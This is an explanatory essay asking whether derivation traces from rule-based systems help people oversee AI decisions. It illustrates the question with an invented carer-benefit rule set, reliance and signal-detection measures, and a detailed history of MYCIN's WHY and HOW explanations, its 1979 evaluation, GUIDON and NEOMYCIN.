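# Do derivation traces from symbolic reasoning systems help people oversee AI decisions?

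## What a derivation trace is and how to tell whether it helps

A symbolic reasoning system is a program that draws conclusions by applying explicit rules to stated facts. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which advised on matters such as medical diagnosis, worked this way, and business rule engines still do. Because such a program works in discrete steps, it can record the rules and facts it used to reach a conclusion. This record is called a derivation trace.

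Designers began showing derivation traces to users in the 1970s, with programs such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. Language models have revived the idea, and many of them write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. In both cases developers hope the trace will help the reader oversee the decision. Oversight here means a person's ability to accept a system's right decisions and stop its wrong ones. Whether a trace improves that ability is a separate question from whether people like the trace or feel they have understood it.

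### A three-rule example

A fact is a statement about the case at hand. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The inference engine is the part of the program that matches rules against facts, adds each new conclusion to the stock of facts, and carries on until it has an answer or no further rule applies. Here is an invented benefit for carers, with one claim:

```
Rule 1   IF   monthly household income is below 1,500
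         THEN the household has a low income
Rule 2   IF   the claimant gives at least 35 hours of care a week
         THEN the claimant is a full-time carer
Rule 3   IF   the household has a low income
         AND  the claimant is a full-time carer
         THEN pay the benefit

Fact A   Monthly household income: 1,380
Fact B   Hours of care a week: 40
```

The engine can start from the two facts and work forward, or start from the question "pay the benefit?" and work back to the facts it needs. Either way it can print the same derivation trace:

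```
1. Monthly household income is 1,380.            Fact A
2. The household has a low income.               Rule 1, from line 1
3. The claimant gives 40 hours of care a week.   Fact B
4. The claimant is a full-time carer.            Rule 2, from line 3
5. Pay the benefit.                              Rule 3, from lines 2 and 4
```

Suppose the claimant's partner has a job, and the figure of 1,380 leaves out the partner's pay. A clerk who sees only "pay the benefit" has no figure to check, but with line 1 of the trace, the clerk can compare the figure with the payslips. The hope is that a person who sees the steps can find the faulty one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe the same intuition about AI explanations in general, that people who see a wrong explanation will look harder at the answer.

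When a decision is wrong, the fault usually lies in a premise, which is a fact or rule that the derivation takes as given, such as Fact A or Rule 2. The move from line 1 to line 2 is almost never the problem, because the engine applies Rule 1 mechanically. The fault can also be a missing rule. If the law bars claimants with large savings but the program has no rule about savings, all five lines are in order and the clerk has to notice that a rule is missing. To find either kind of fault, the clerk needs something from outside the trace, such as the payslips or knowledge of the current law.

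### A true record, a good reason, a better judgment

A trace is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. The carer trace is faithful more or less by construction, since the engine writes a line each time it applies a rule. But it contains no justification, meaning a reason why the rule itself is correct. In this case, that would be a reason why the threshold should be 35 hours. If the legislature lowered the threshold to 30 hours and nobody updated Rule 2, the engine would refuse a claimant with 32 hours and produce a faithful trace, even though the refusal had no justification. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case from MYCIN, which had a rule that treated living in California's San Joaquin Valley as a sign that an infection might be fungal. The program contained no explanation of how living there leads to an infection.

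Now suppose the office fixes this by attaching to every line the statute, the reason for the threshold and the relevant court rulings. The trace now justifies the conclusion, but it runs to forty pages and the clerk has six minutes for each claim. The clerk signs the same claims as before, so the added justification has not improved the clerk's judgment.

An explanation can also help a reader judge a decision without being faithful to how the decision was made. For example, a program might decide claims by a statistical score, while a second routine afterwards looks for legal conditions the claim meets and prints them with page references to the file. The printout doesn't describe how the program reached its decision, but a clerk can still check each condition against the file and will catch some claims that fail them. Fok and Weld (2023) defend roughly this position in *In Search of Verifiability*,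 arguing that for a single isolated decision, it matters more that a person can check the answer than that the explanation is faithful. They grant that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system is good at. That is a large concession for oversight, because if the score depended partly on the claimant's postcode, a clerk checking conditions one claim at a time might never find out.

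### Counting what the reader does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework that divides human oversight into monitoring, where a person notices cues that something is wrong, and intervention, where the person has the means to stop or change the outcome. A trace can supply cues for monitoring, but it can't give a clerk the authority to reject the AI's decision.

Four measures capture most of how well people monitor a system's decisions. Acceptance is how often people agree with the system, whether it is right or wrong. Discrimination is how much more often they accept its right decisions than its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong decision, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

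In this example with invented numbers, a reader sees 100 decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, either without a trace, with trace A, or with trace B.

| | No trace | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | 12 | 19 | 4 |
| Acceptance | 72% | 95% | 76% |
| Discrimination, in percentage points | 75 − 60 = 15 | 95 − 95 = 0 | 90 − 20 = 70 |
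| Wrong decisions stopped | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Correct calls (right accepted plus wrong stopped) | 68 | 77 | 88 |

Both traces raise acceptance, but only trace B improves oversight. With trace A, the reader accepts 95% of the right decisions and 95% of the wrong ones, so acceptance no longer depends on whether a decision is right.

The bottom row can mislead, because a researcher who reported only correct calls would credit trace A with a gain of nine. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that accuracy can rise because people adopt correct advice more often or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and the accuracy figure alone does not show which. Trace A gains because the program is right 80 times in 100, so a reader who accepts more of its advice moves towards a score of 80. Someone who accepted everything unread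 would score exactly 80 and beat the reader of trace A. Advice from a strong system generally has this effect. In an analysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), taking more advice helps whenever the AI is much more accurate than the person.

With trace A, the office accepts 16 more right decisions and 7 more wrong ones than it does with no trace. Trace A therefore leaves the office worse off if accepting a wrong decision does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as rejecting a right one (16 divided by 7).

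Some researchers express the same distinction through signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use its two standard quantities:

```
sensitivity   d' = Z(H) − Z(F)
criterion     c  = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]
```

For the clerk, H is the share of right decisions accepted and F is the share of wrong decisions accepted. Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. Sensitivity (d') measures how well the reader tells right decisions from wrong ones. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence the reader wants before accepting, and a lower value means less. Without a trace, d' is 0.42 and c is −0.46. With trace A, d' is 0 and c is −1.64, which means the reader no longer tells right decisions from wrong ones and accepts on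 very little evidence. With trace B, d' is 2.12 and c is −0.22. The reader of trace B accepts more decisions than the unaided reader but also wants more evidence before accepting, which the acceptance rate alone would not show.

Agreement is also a weak measure of reliance because a clerk who would have paid the claim anyway agrees with the program without relying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of such measures, describes the common remedy, in which the person first decides alone, then sees the program's decision and may revise. Researchers can then count how often people change a wrong decision to a right one, and how often they keep a right decision when the program's is wrong. This makes the study somewhat less realistic, since a clerk who has already worked through the claim is in a different position from one who sees the program's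 answer first.

Fok and Weld object to judging a person's reliance on a program by whether its answer was right. If a program is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person is sensible to accept its answer, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This is a good objection to blaming a reader for a single decision, but a weaker one to comparing traces over the same 100 decisions, because the program's accuracy stays fixed and only the trace changes.

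### The cost of checking

One possible reason a trace might produce column A and not column B is the time and effort needed to check a decision with the trace's help. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh effort against reward when choosing whether to accept an answer, check it, or do the task alone. In their framework, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Suppose the clerk needs twenty minutes to work out a claim from the file. A trace that takes eighteen minutes to check will change very little, but one that takes three minutes might change a lot. Raising the stakes should also reduce overreliance, because the benefit of being right goes up.

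Fok and Weld compare the favourable case to a maze. Finding a way out is slow, but if the program draws its path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A five-line derivation seems similarly easy to check, which is probably the best argument for using derivation traces for oversight.

The comparison has limits, though. A false line 1 does not prove that the carer has no claim, just as a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. The carer may qualify under another rule, so a clerk who finds the error still has to decide the case from scratch. A decision can also be wrong when every line of the trace seems credible, for example because the partner's payslip is missing from the file. The clerk can read the five lines in seconds, but most of the effort of verifying a short derivation trace goes into checking its premises, which the trace lists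 but does not help anyone look up.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that an evaluation should match the claim it supports. Claims about derivation traces rest on several different kinds of evidence, and people often support a claim with the wrong kind.

Design analysis means reading the program and working out how it produces its trace. An engineer can use it to establish whether the trace is faithful and whether the program contains any justification for its rules, but not what a clerk will do with the printout.

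Surveys record what people want from an explanation and how they rate the one they got. The answers are decent evidence about whether people would be willing to use a system, but poor evidence about oversight, because the reader of trace A might well give it the highest rating for being clear and letting them work quickly. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat satisfaction with an explanation and performance with the system as separate measures.

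Usage records, such as the logs of a working system, show whether people open the trace during ordinary work, with its usual deadlines. But logs seldom include the right answer to check decisions against. Comparing people who open traces with people who don't also reveals little about whether the trace helps, because those who open them may already be more careful, or may do so only for doubtful cases.

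In a comprehension test, researchers ask people who have read a trace questions with known answers, such as what the program would conclude for a claimant with 34 hours of care, or which fact would have to change to reverse the decision. The correct answers show readers' tested understanding, which can differ from their felt understanding, or how well they say they followed the trace. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that people can believe they understand a model better than they do. Even tested understanding is not enough for oversight, because a reader may reliably predict that the program will refuse a claim at 34 hours without knowing that the law now sets the threshold at 30.

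Only a decision experiment can produce the figures in the table above. Researchers randomly assign people to see decisions with or without a trace, include some wrong decisions, and count which ones people accept. The group without a trace is essential because a reliance figure means little without a benchmark. *Explain To Decide* (2023) repeats this warning in its review of the field. The wrong decisions are also essential, because in an experiment with only right decisions, trace A would beat trace B by 95% to 90%. The experiment also needs enough wrong decisions. With 20, each one changes a reader's measured overreliance by five percentage points.

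Decision experiments also have limits. The participants are often crowd workers who know little about the task and have little at stake, a weakness that Raees and Papangelis stress. The results might be better or worse with a clerk who has years of experience. A good result also doesn't establish that the trace was faithful, since an invented rationale that was easy to check could produce column B too.

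## How MYCIN explained its advice

MYCIN, the program with the San Joaquin Valley rule, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. The task is difficult because treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism, so doctors choose drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous organisms.

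A doctor consulted MYCIN at a computer terminal by typing answers to 50 or 60 questions. The program then printed a list of likely organisms and a recommended treatment. At any question, the doctor could type WHY instead of an answer.

### Rules, certainty factors and backward chaining

The 1975 version had 200 rules, according to Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, and by 1978 there were almost 500. This is Rule 037, slightly reworded:

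```
Rule 037
IF    the organism's gram stain is negative
AND   the organism is rod-shaped
AND   the organism is facultative (grows with or without oxygen)
AND   the patient did not catch the infection in hospital
THEN  the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae   (0.8)
ALSO  the organism is Pseudomonas aeruginosa           (0.1)
```

The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The numbers on the right are certainty factors, which run from −1 (disproved) through 0 (no evidence, or evidence that balances out) to +1 (known to be true). Medical experts set the factor for each rule. Facts have certainty factors too, and a doctor who was only fairly sure of an answer could attach one to it.

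To apply a rule, MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. If two rules support the same conclusion, with strengths X and Y, the program combines them:

```
strength from one rule   =  rule's factor × certainty of its weakest condition
strength from two rules  =  X + Y × (1 − X)
```

Suppose the first, second and fourth conditions of Rule 037 are certain and the third has a certainty of 0.8. The rule then gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the Enterobacteriaceae. A second rule contributing 0.5 would raise this to 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

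These numbers are not probabilities. For a single organism, MYCIN once printed 0.74 for *E. coli*, 0.7 for *Bacteroides* and 0.4 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which add up to more than 1. The project's retrospective chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, recommends reading them only as rough bands (high, medium, low or none), so a doctor shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 0.74 and 0.7.

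MYCIN used backward chaining, meaning it started from a goal and looked for the facts it needed. The top goal was to decide on a treatment. That required knowing whether any organism needed treating, so the program looked up the rules that could settle this, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. This continued until it reached facts that no rule could supply, which MYCIN asked the doctor for. It also asked for most laboratory results directly, before trying to infer them from rules.

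With this design, MYCIN asked almost every question because a rule needed the answer, and it could cite that rule as the reason. The exceptions were a few basic questions, such as where a culture came from. MYCIN asked these at the start, even if no rule needed the answers yet, because physicians were annoyed when they came late.

### Turning LISP into English

The builders wrote the rules in LISP, a programming language that few doctors could read. For example, the condition that an organism is rod-shaped was written as (SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD). To translate the rules into English, the builders gave every function and medical term a short English phrase, sometimes with blanks. The program filled the blanks in one phrase with the translations of others until it had a whole sentence. The wording also depended on the certainty factor. A factor of 0.8 or more became "strongly suggestive evidence",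 0.4 up to 0.8 became "suggestive evidence", and anything lower became "weakly suggestive evidence".

About 60 basic functions were enough to write all the rules. If an expert added a rule made from the usual parts, the program could therefore translate it immediately, without anyone writing a description of it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a second use for these templates. A template specifies what each position in a LISP expression holds, so the program can search its own rules. To find every rule that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, it looks for that name in the position reserved for the conclusion's value.

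### WHY goes up the tree and HOW goes down

During a consultation, MYCIN kept a record called the history tree. Each node was a goal, together with the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried in order to reach that goal. For each rule, the node recorded whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. When a rule needed a fact that the program didn't have yet, finding that fact became a new goal underneath. This is part of a tree from Scott and colleagues, simplified:

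```
GOAL: identity of organism 1
  asked question 7; tried Rule 009 (failed), Rule 003 (succeeded) ...
  |
  +-- GOAL: gram stain of organism 1
  |     asked question 11; no rules
  |
  +-- GOAL: category of organism 1
        tried Rule 037 (succeeded) ...
        |
        +-- GOAL: did the patient catch the infection in hospital?
              asked question 15; no rules
```

The tree shows the position after the doctor had answered question 15, which asked whether the infection was hospital-acquired. Before answering, the doctor typed WHY.

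The program starts at the bottom node and goes up one level, through Rule 037, to the goal of finding the organism's category. It first restates the question in full, because WHY alone could mean several things. It then gives the higher goal and prints Rule 037 with its conditions in two groups. Conditions 1.1 to 1.3 (negative stain, rod-shaped, facultative) are already established, and condition 1.4, about the hospital, is still open.

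If the doctor types WHY again, the program goes up another level, from the organism's category to its identity. Rule 003 links the two. Its first condition, that the blood culture came from a sterile source, is already established. Its second is that the organism's need for oxygen matches that of at least one member of the category. If both hold, the rule assigns a certainty of 0.9 to each matching member. The doctor can keep typing WHY until the program reaches the top goal.

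HOW searches the tree in the other direction. When the doctor types HOW 1.1, the program looks up the gram stain node, finds question 11 and no rules, and replies that the doctor supplied this fact in answer to question 11. When the doctor types HOW 1.3, the program looks up the node for the organism's need for oxygen, which isn't in the part of the tree shown above. It replies that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen).

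The reply to HOW 1.1 could help a doctor catch a typing mistake, because it identifies a particular answer the doctor can compare with the laboratory report. The reply to HOW 1.3 gives the certainty of "facultative" as only 0.8, a figure the first WHY left out when it listed "facultative" among the established facts. MYCIN treated a condition like this one as true once its certainty passed 0.2, so "established" meant much less than a doctor would probably assume.

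The reply to the first WHY also included Rule 037's own factor of 0.8, or "strongly suggestive evidence". With one condition at 0.8, the program could store the conclusion with a strength of at most 0.64, which MYCIN called only "suggestive". The reply stated the rule accurately, but a doctor who typed WHY only once could easily come away too confident.

### Questions after the consultation

The WHY and HOW commands followed the program's current line of reasoning. A doctor who suspected a different organism also needed to ask why the program had rejected it. For such questions, MYCIN had a question answerer that accepted typed English, intended mainly for use at the end of a session.

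MYCIN interpreted doctors' questions by matching words and patterns, without analysing the language in depth. It reduced each word to a root form using a dictionary of about 1,400 words, then compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question. Next it looked for the organism, rule or property mentioned in the question. A routine written for that type of question then searched the history tree or the rules and filled in an answer template. Doctors had to use the program's own labels, such as ORGANISM-1, for anything specific to the patient.

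In one example, the user asks why MYCIN ruled out *Streptococcus*. MYCIN answers that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as *Streptococcus*, and that this rule requires a round organism. The user then asks why the organism isn't round, and MYCIN replies that it is definitely rod-shaped. This exchange could be very useful for oversight, because a doctor who believes the patient has a streptococcal infection would know after two questions to check whether the laboratory got the organism's shape wrong.

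Other answers left more work to the reader. When asked how it had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, MYCIN listed the doctor's earlier answer, at 0.3, and three rules with running totals of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The reader would have to run the combining formula backwards to find out which rule mattered most. Rule 003 contributed about 0.42, more than either of the others. A question about how MYCIN had used one organism's need for oxygen returned 17 rule numbers: three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but didn't succeed. The user could ask why any of those nine had failed, but a busy doctor would have little reason to go through them.

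### How faithful the trace was

MYCIN's trace was faithful by construction. The program translated the same stored rules for the doctor that it ran, and it recorded each conclusion as it drew it. Nobody had to write a separate account of the reasoning that might stop matching the program.

MYCIN's explanations had some weak points. People wrote the English phrases by hand, so a badly chosen phrase could misdescribe a rule. The explanation routines also did not read the code that selected and tried rules. Programmers had written their own knowledge of that code into the routines, so the explanations could have become false if someone had changed the code without updating the routines. And since the tree held no record of rules that the program never tried, the program partly reconstructed its answers about rejected organisms by reading through the rules afterwards and working out what had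 stopped them.

The largest exception was the choice of drugs, the part of the advice that the doctor would act on. MYCIN identified organisms with rules, but it originally chose drugs with ordinary LISP code, which the explanation routines couldn't translate. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter by the project's members, William Clancey worked on moving this procedure into rules so that the program could explain it.

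Shortliffe's account includes an earlier version of Rule 037 that has no condition about whether the patient caught the infection in a hospital. With that version, MYCIN would have applied the rule to hospital infections as well, and the trace would not have shown that a condition was missing, just as the trace in the carer example did not show the missing savings rule. Even the later version doesn't explain why it matters where the patient caught the infection. Clancey later studied this kind of gap.

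### Debugging came first

The first version of WHY was a tool for programmers. Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in LISP, to help him find faults in the program. At the group's weekly meetings, members realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician, so they built the translator. The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, described no explanations more elaborate than these translated rules.

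In the same year Anthony Gorry, who was working on a program for kidney disease at MIT, published an essay that influenced the Stanford group. He argued that for experts to use and improve a program themselves, it had to show them the steps and facts behind a conclusion so they could make corrections. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW and the history tree as part of his work on TEIRESIAS, a program that helped medical experts correct MYCIN's rules.

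An expert using TEIRESIAS began with a case that MYCIN had got wrong. The expert said which organisms were missing from the conclusions and which should not be there, then traced the reasoning back to find the faulty or missing rule. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* treats explanation as a precondition for this work, since experts have to find out what the program already contains before they can correct it. The trace narrowed the search, but when several rules linked the data to a wrong conclusion, any of them might be at fault. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that TEIRESIAS left this judgment largely to the expert.

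Clancey (2019) recalled in a conference talk that the team used MYCIN's explanation system every day to refine its medical models. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) also describes explanations as a way to check that new rules work properly. This is good evidence that developers found the traces useful, but weaker evidence of how much the traces helped, because the project's accounts don't compare debugging with and without them.

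Physicians would not necessarily benefit from the explanations in the same way as developers. A developer usually starts with a case that an expert has already marked as wrong, knows the rules well, and can spend an afternoon on one fault. A physician with a sick patient doesn't know whether the advice is wrong and has to find out, possibly in only a few minutes. The physician also can't repair a bad rule, only follow or reject the advice.

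The group's *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five reasons for an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It points out that physicians have to understand the basis of a program's advice because they are legally and morally responsible for what they do with it, but it does not list helping them reject bad advice as a reason.

### What the 1979 evaluation tested

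MYCIN's best-known evaluation appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues used ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases, which had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections.

For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN, five from infectious disease faculty at Stanford, and one each from a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions wrote down what they would prescribe, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They didn't know who had written which prescription, or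 that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
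| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists, but not that it was better. Its 65% approval rate also looks less disappointing given how little the evaluators agreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* later reported that any two of them agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only about 59% of the time.

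The evaluation tested MYCIN's advice but not its explanations. The evaluators saw a case summary and a list of drugs in a standard format. They couldn't have seen a trace, because a printout of numbered rules would have revealed which prescriber was the computer. Yu and colleagues mention the program's ability to justify its recommendations only as a further feature that might help physicians, and they leave its effect on patient care an open question.

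In three of the ten cases, MYCIN's treatment did not win the approval of most evaluators. In each, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators preferred a combination of drugs. Researchers could have used these cases in an experiment on oversight by showing physicians the three disputed recommendations mixed in with the accepted ones, letting half of the physicians type WHY and HOW, and recording which recommendations each group followed. The traces might not have helped much, since the evaluators objected to the choice of drugs and MYCIN's treatment had covered the organism in every case.

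No study of MYCIN appears to have measured whether physicians caught more of its errors when they could use WHY and HOW. In the two evaluations before 1979, specialists graded the program, but nobody assessed how well they spotted its mistakes. In the first, five Stanford specialists each ran one case on the program and read printouts of 14 more. In the second, ten specialists worked from patients' charts. The MYCIN group also surveyed physicians, but about what they wanted from such systems. It had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards, where physicians would have used the explanations while treating patients, but that trial never took place, and the group retired the infectious disease rules in 1978.

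## What MYCIN's traces left out, and how NEOMYCIN was rebuilt

MYCIN's rules remained in use after the plan to test them on hospital wards ended. William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, reused them in GUIDON, a program that taught medical students to diagnose infections and was running by early 1979. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reported his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. Reusing the rules had seemed likely to save work because MYCIN could already explain how it used them.

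### GUIDON and the student with a good reason

GUIDON took a case that MYCIN had solved and discussed it with a student, who asked for findings and offered hypotheses. About 200 tutoring rules controlled the conversation, and Clancey kept them separate from the medical rules. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) recalls that he needed only about an hour to make the same tutoring rules work with a set of rules on structural engineering.

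When a student proposed an organism, GUIDON compared the proposal with what MYCIN had concluded by that point in the case. In one session about a 34-year-old patient, the student proposed *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this organism. But the student's reason matched one of the MYCIN rules GUIDON was supposed to teach, which treated *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients aged 15 to 55.

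The rule had other conditions that MYCIN had not yet evaluated. Until it did, it had no conclusion about *Neisseria*, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave. The student had probably thought of meningitis after a few early clues and then considered which organisms are common at that age. MYCIN would consider *Neisseria* only after working through its evidence on whether the patient had an infection, whether it was meningitis, and whether the meningitis was bacterial. The rule gave GUIDON no way to distinguish the patient's age, which was the medical evidence, from the other conditions, which only controlled when to consider that evidence.

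A failed reuse like this one is strong evidence about what a program contains. If the program can't produce a reason, and someone who studies all 400 rules can't find it there either, then one example is enough to establish that the reason is missing. But the failure doesn't measure how much students learned from GUIDON, or show that they would have learned more if they had been given the missing reason. Students also need more from an explanation than physicians do. A physician may already know why steroids raise the risk of infection, whereas a student has to learn it and then solve the next case alone. The gaps Clancey found in MYCIN's traces are therefore real, but a specialist could fill some of them from memory.

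### The tetracycline rule

Clancey sorted what the rules left out into support, structure and strategy. Support is the justification for a rule. Structure is the set of categories that organise findings and diseases, for example by classing bacterial meningitis as a kind of meningitis. Strategy is the plan for choosing which goal or hypothesis to pursue next.

His example of missing support is a rule about tetracycline, an antibiotic:

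```
MYCIN's rule     patient under 8  ->  do not prescribe tetracycline

Missing chain    a young child takes tetracycline
                 -> the drug binds to growing bone (chelation)
                 -> the teeth become discoloured
                 -> this is an undesirable change to the body
                 -> do not prescribe tetracycline
```

In April 1975, a few months after joining the project, Clancey wrote an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

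The missing chain matters for oversight because it shows when to break the rule. If tetracycline is the only drug available for an infection that could kill a four-year-old, a physician who knows the chain can prescribe it and accept the stained teeth. The trace contains only the prohibition, so a physician can't tell from it whether the danger is cosmetic or fatal.

The San Joaquin Valley rule has a similar weakness. In the years before Clancey's paper, people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not visited the valley got meningitis from *Coccidioides*, a fungus that lives there. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus to them. The rule is no help with these patients because it treats time spent in the valley as the warning sign, but a physician who knows that the valley matters only because people are exposed to the fungus there can work out what happened.

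Supplying the missing reasons was difficult. When the group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The explanations also had no natural stopping point. Explaining how tetracycline binds to bone, for example, soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand. Most rules against giving an antibiotic are based on some undesirable change in the body, such as black teeth, and people don't need to be told why that is undesirable.

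But a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited this explanation, though Clancey still recommends it as a memory aid. It works for remembering the rule, but a student who reasons from a false mechanism may misjudge when the rule fails.

For many medical rules, Clancey argues against putting the causal steps in the trace by adding them as new rules, because physicians can't observe most of those steps. For example, they don't see bacteria travel from the mouth to the lungs and on to the lining of the brain. They usually diagnose the infection first, then infer the route to check that everything fits.

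He therefore wrote a small program that kept the justifications beside the rules. It covered MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and linked the findings in each rule to a step in the usual course of an infection. The justification for the rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus* was that alcoholics can breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms to the lungs, and that their defences against infection are weak. This justifies the rule but does not record how MYCIN reached its conclusion, because MYCIN went directly from alcoholism to *Diplococcus* without using either step. An error in the justification would not have changed any diagnosis, so running more cases would not have exposed it.

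### Conditions that were really instructions

A rule about steroids shows how MYCIN's builders put structure and strategy into the rules without labelling them:

```
Rule 543
IF    the infection is meningitis
AND   there is only circumstantial evidence
AND   the infection is bacterial
AND   the patient is taking corticosteroids
THEN  the organism may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
      or Pseudomonas aeruginosa
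```

Circumstantial evidence here means the patient's history and circumstances, as opposed to organisms seen in the laboratory. The order of conditions joined by AND mattered in MYCIN, although it does not in logic, because the program pursued them one after another. It therefore established that the infection was meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial. Moving from a general category to a more specific one is a sensible plan, but the program contained no statement of the plan or list of the categories. The rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A doctor who typed WHY could see both conditions in the reply but could not find out why one came before the other.

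Only the last of Rule 543's four conditions is about steroids. The rule's justification is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. The other three conditions set the context in which the rule applies. MYCIN printed all four in the same format.

Rule 535 has the same three context conditions and also requires that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. If all of these hold, it gives weak evidence for *Diplococcus* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). The age condition is of another kind, unrelated to how the bacteria behave. The builders added it so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic.

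In the *Neisseria* rule, by contrast, the patient's age was evidence. GUIDON could not distinguish the two uses of age, and a person reading the trace would need to know enough medicine to do so. Someone who didn't might conclude from Rule 535 that *Diplococcus* mainly attacks adults. The condition could also cause a mistake. If a 16-year-old patient drinks heavily, Rule 535 fails because of the patient's age. The trace would show that failure accurately, but the medical link between drinking and infection would still hold. Clancey notes that a young age only makes alcoholism unlikely, and suggests giving the relation a certainty factor.

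Sometimes there was no hidden reason for the order of MYCIN's questions. In one consultation, it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, epiglottitis (a throat infection), ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions on alcoholism and the spleen both concerned *Diplococcus*, but three questions about a different organism came between them. A physician would normally group such questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which its builders had entered them.

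MYCIN asked about alcoholism before the spleen only because one rule had a lower number, so any medical explanation of the order would have been made up. The order could also mislead a doctor who tried to infer the program's reasoning from its questions, because a change of subject did not mean that MYCIN had stopped considering an organism.

### Rebuilding the program around a teacher's advice

By late 1979 Clancey was designing a replacement called NEOMYCIN. He and his colleague Reed Letsinger started by giving cases to Tim Beckett, a physician with a reputation at Stanford as a good teacher, rather than by tidying the old rules. They recorded how he solved the cases and what he told students in class.

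Beckett's advice contained few medical terms. He told students to ask general questions before narrowing down, to think of serious causes as well as common ones, and to avoid "leaving out the important things on top", meaning broad categories of disease other than infection. Clancey realised that a program could store this advice as a procedure, separate from the medical facts the procedure uses.

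NEOMYCIN also needed more medical knowledge than MYCIN. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, point out that MYCIN interpreted laboratory cultures but had no knowledge of what should make a physician order one. MYCIN's user had already decided that meningitis was possible. NEOMYCIN started from complaints such as a headache and a stiff neck and had to consider competing explanations, including migraine and a brain abscess.

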